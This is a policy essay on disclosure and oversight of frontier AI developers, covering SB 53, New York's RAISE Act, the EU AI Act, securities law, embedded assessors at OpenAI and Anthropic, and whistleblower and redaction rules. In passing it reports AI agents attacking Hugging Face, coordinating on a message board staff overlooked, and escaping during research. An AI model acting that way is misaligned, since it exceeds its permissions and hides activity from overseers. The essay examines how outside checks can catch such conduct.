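The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group PBC to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. California Attorney General Bonta announced the concessions he had obtained from OpenAI on October 28, 2025 (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*), and Not For Private Gain expected the first report about a year later. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by late November 2026. This isn't clearly a breach, because companies often take a few months after a year ends to report on it. But the delay is unfortunate, because the public has unusually strong reason to want the report.

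Until it appears, the best standard for judging it is a list of eight topics that the coalition Not For Private Gain wants it to cover. Most concern oversight, such as when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its powers and how it learned about incidents. The coalition also asks whether the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. Another topic is an old promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the PBC's corporate charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The coalition wants to know whether OpenAI still intends to keep this promise and how it would do so.

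Incidents are probably the most revealing topic, because OpenAI could cover them with a few dates, such as when the SSC first heard about the agents' message board. A paragraph stating good intentions about assisting a rival would be much easier to write but much less useful.

The PBC writes this report, so it would be describing the work of its own overseer. The SSC could add its own section, as Anthropic's trustees do.

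### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

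When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of those risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. At launch, the company in the invented case would have to summarize its assessment of the dangerous laboratory procedure, though it might describe the risk as "low but present" without giving the figure of 11 in 200.

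OpenAI's framework has already caused a dispute. In May 2026 the company promised to rate each new model from one to three on cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reported that by mid-September it had not published these ratings for any major release since May, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to assessments it had published under its older Preparedness Framework.

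That reply seems incomplete, because the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have rated the models privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the assessments its framework calls for.

SB 53 also gives developers an awkward incentive to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has promised less. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models, but under its newer framework it only "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, so it would probably have been little help with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

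SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack. If so, the definition is too narrow.

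The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the attack, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53, including by adding shutdown controls and independent audits.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version follows California's SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A developer that operates in both states will probably prepare its first report to meet New York's deadline.

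The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. Developers give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with few redactions. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The EU's rules therefore give the regulator more information than California's do, but may give the public less.

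The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Unlike SB 53, the code clearly requires developers to report a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt.

### Reports to investors

A company that sells its shares to the public must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Securities law covers information that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a safety problem is relevant to these reports if it could cost the company a lot of money.

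A listed company doesn't have to announce every important fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. The company in the invented case might be telling a half-truth if it told investors that its safeguards "could prove inadequate" when it knew they had already failed 11 times in 200. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet on a similar theory. Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed after its managers learned that a software bug had exposed users' data.

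The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic's preliminary prospectus has nearly 100 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that AI could threaten human existence. The columnist thought this effort to warn investors was remarkable, while Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down the danger. They could both be right, because a company can list many possible disasters without indicating how likely they are. General warnings help protect Anthropic from lawsuits, but investors would learn more about its safeguards from test results.

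### Deadlines, redactions and penalties

| Rule | What is due and when | Who receives it | What the company may leave out | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware, section 366 | Benefit statement at least every two years | Stockholders | The board chooses the objectives and measures | No set fine |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Mission report every year | The public | No published list of grounds | No set fine; the attorneys general could try to enforce the agreements |
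| California, SB 53 | Framework, reviewed yearly; model report at release; internal-use summary about every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The public for the framework and model reports; the state for the rest | In published documents: trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | Up to $1 million per violation |
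| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly as in California, but incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework and model reports; first incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | Public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
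| US securities law, for listed companies | Annual and quarterly reports; certain events within four business days | The public | Some confidential details in contracts, if they are not material | SEC penalties and investors' damages, with no overall cap |

The penalties differ greatly. The company in the invented case would lose $150 million in profit for each week of delay, so a $1 million fine would equal the profit lost in a little over an hour of delay. If its annual revenue were $50 billion, the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion.

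SB 53 has the most useful rule on redactions. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator who doubts the explanation can ask for the original.

These rules cover facts and risk assessments but generally not legal opinions. One exception is that companies selling shares to the public must file a law firm's opinion, but that opinion only confirms that the shares are valid. In the invented case, the company would not have to publish the 14-page memorandum on its safeguards. But it could break the law by telling the public that the safeguards worked, even if nobody outside the company saw the memorandum.

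### The summer pilot at OpenAI

Outside assessors can publish findings that no law requires a company to disclose, but only if their contracts allow it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report.

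METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to work as an embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside a developer with access to its systems and records. According to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

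The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI on October 22, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future. They also said they had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported making.

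The redaction terms are the weakest part of the arrangement. When a summary is short, readers can't tell whether there was little to report or OpenAI cut it heavily. A confidential full report would still be useful if it reached the right people inside OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff sent the 61 pages to the PBC's directors, the SSC's chair should have received them too.

### Apollo's terms

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, the day California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked these agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

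The best-documented agreement is with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will publish two reports, each describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions they couldn't assess.

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and time periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may not withhold information merely to avoid looking bad. Similarly, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from what it publishes, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can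 then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

The terms for talking to employees are much tighter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

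These terms work fairly well for finding out what a model does but poorly for showing what a manager did. If, for example, a tester tells Apollo that a model gave usable help in 11 of 200 attempts, Apollo can repeat the test and publish its own result, provided it has access to that model. If the tester adds that a manager left the result out of the board's papers, Apollo would need an email or a copy of the papers to establish that, and OpenAI could argue that both fall outside the agreed claims.

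A confirmation rule has some justification, because an employee may misremember or repeat gossip, and the company should have a chance to correct her. But the rule would work better if OpenAI had to confirm, deny or correct a statement within, say, ten business days, and if Apollo could publish the statement as unconfirmed when OpenAI didn't respond in time.

### The other three assessors

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and wanted to analyze internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

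Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems' behavior, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction after an incident in which models escaped during research. In a longer assessment in early 2027, Transluce should learn how test results influence release decisions. That might be the most useful information for an overseer in any of the four agreements.

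Goodfire analyzes what happens inside a model as it works. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. That makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI can reasonably hire a contractor to make models safer, but it shouldn't count one as an independent check.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, and "cool off" periods. Such a period could matter a great deal, because an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI next month has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

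### Anthropic's embedded researchers

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and Altman made his promise in response. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers this access in October. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic keeps this commitment in its registration statement, but treats slower development as something the whole industry would have to agree on.

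This seems to provide considerably better access than OpenAI's agreements, because an assessor who can read what employees read may find a problem nobody thought to put in the contract. But access doesn't include the right to publish. Most employees can publish almost none of what they read, so METR's right to publish needs its own clause.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He has a point, but six people could still choose a few important decisions, such as one release and one restart after an incident, and follow each from the first test result to the board's papers. They would do better to report on these decisions in detail than to certify the whole company.

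### Critics and OpenAI's reply

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read its internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

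thezvi makes what seems the most important objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the question an SSC member or an attorney general would most want an outsider to answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was more positive, and considered the agreements reasonable as a first step toward broader ones.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She added that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. AI companies also worry that an assessor could take their secrets to a competitor, according to Reuters reporting that CNA mentions. That worry justifies supervised devices and a temporary ban on working for rivals, but it hardly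 justifies letting the company choose which employees the assessor interviews.

The critics are right that this isn't the employee-level access that was promised, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to their colleagues. The publication terms have improved, though, because OpenAI accepted terms from Apollo that it had not given METR and Redwood in July.

### What employees can report

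An assessor who can't talk freely to staff may miss problems that employees could report directly to an authority. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them.

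Journalists and outside assessors aren't on that list. A safety engineer who tells Apollo about a missing test result may therefore have no protection under SB 53, even if the attorney general would have welcomed the same information. Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's SSC aren't expressly on the list either. A court might accept them as people with authority over her, but an employee shouldn't have to risk her job on that. Both companies could solve this by promising in writing not to punish anyone for telling an overseer about a safety problem.

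Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a supervisor, but it doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. Anyone can report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop them. Federal trade secret law also protects a person who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. The safety engineer could therefore include the test log in such a report, even if the log contained trade secrets.

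SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and to give those who do monthly updates on its response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. The reports should therefore reach Zico Kolter at OpenAI and the directors elected by the trust at Anthropic.

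Waiting a quarter is too long if the launch is three weeks away, so companies should send directors any report about an upcoming release within a day or two. Even a fast channel works only if someone recognizes the danger. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May might not have used one, because staff didn't understand its significance at the time.

### Stricter limits on lawyers

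The in-house lawyer who read the safeguards memorandum is far less free to speak out than the engineer who ran the tests. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything she learns while representing a client, including facts that aren't privileged. In California, she may reveal this information without the client's consent only to prevent a crime that she reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If the launch would break a safety statute that carries only civil penalties, that exception probably doesn't apply. Most other states let lawyers reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury even when no crime is involved.

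Federal rules sometimes allow a lawyer at a listed company to go to the SEC, as well as the board, to prevent a serious violation that would harm investors. California's confidentiality rule has no matching exception, so a lawyer there would want independent advice before relying on the federal one.

The engineer could send Bonta the test log, but the lawyer generally couldn't send him her memorandum, even if it contained the only clear explanation of the log. This difference is a good reason to keep engineers' findings out of documents that only lawyers control.

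### Publishing a finding

Suppose an outside laboratory confirms that the model gave usable help in 11 of 200 attempts and sends the company its report. Someone who knows the case should first remove any legal advice, such as a paragraph on whether the launch would break a statute. The number of attempts, the safeguards tested and the time the laboratory had are facts, so they should stay in the public version. The laboratory should make the final edit, because a company that rewrites an assessment can change its meaning without redacting anything.

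The company can then propose redactions. SB 53's list of grounds would work well, with personal privacy added, but embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit should not count as grounds. Each redaction should be as small as possible. For example, the laboratory could hide the wording of the successful requests and still publish how many succeeded.

The laboratory should record every proposal in a log, including the ones it rejects. A log for this report might look like this:

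| Passage | Decision | Reason | Effect on readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the 11 successful requests | Remove until the company fixes the safeguards | Public safety | They can't repeat the test |
| Name of the laboratory procedure | Replace with a general description | Public safety | They can't fully judge how serious the help was |
| Names of two testers | Replace with job titles | Privacy | None |
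| Statement that the laboratory had only four days | Keep | The company objected that it made the testing look rushed | They can see a limit of the assessment |

The public version should include the log, with descriptions shortened where they would reveal a secret. The directors and overseers should receive the full report and log immediately, because they need the finding before the launch. The public may have to wait until publishing the finding would no longer help an attacker.

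Security researchers have long worked with deadlines of this kind. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* asks people who report security flaws to keep them confidential until the company authorizes release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn at least $10,000, after waiting at least 30 days from when it fixes the flaw. Automatic publication is better because a company that must authorize a release can delay it by not replying.

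A sensible deadline for publishing the laboratory's report would be 30 days after the company fixes the safeguards or 90 days after it receives the report, whichever comes first. Without the 90-day limit, a company could postpone publication by never finishing the fix. If the flaw is still dangerous on day 90, the laboratory can publish the finding and withhold the details that would help someone exploit it.

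Finally, the contract should name the person who settles disagreements over redactions, who should be neither the company's general counsel nor the laboratory's director. The two sides could choose a retired judge, with a security expert as adviser, and agree on how to split their fees before the work begins. The judge would have ten business days to rule. If the judge misses that deadline, the laboratory should publish the report with the contested passages blacked out and marked as disputed, and restore them if the judge later rules in its favor.
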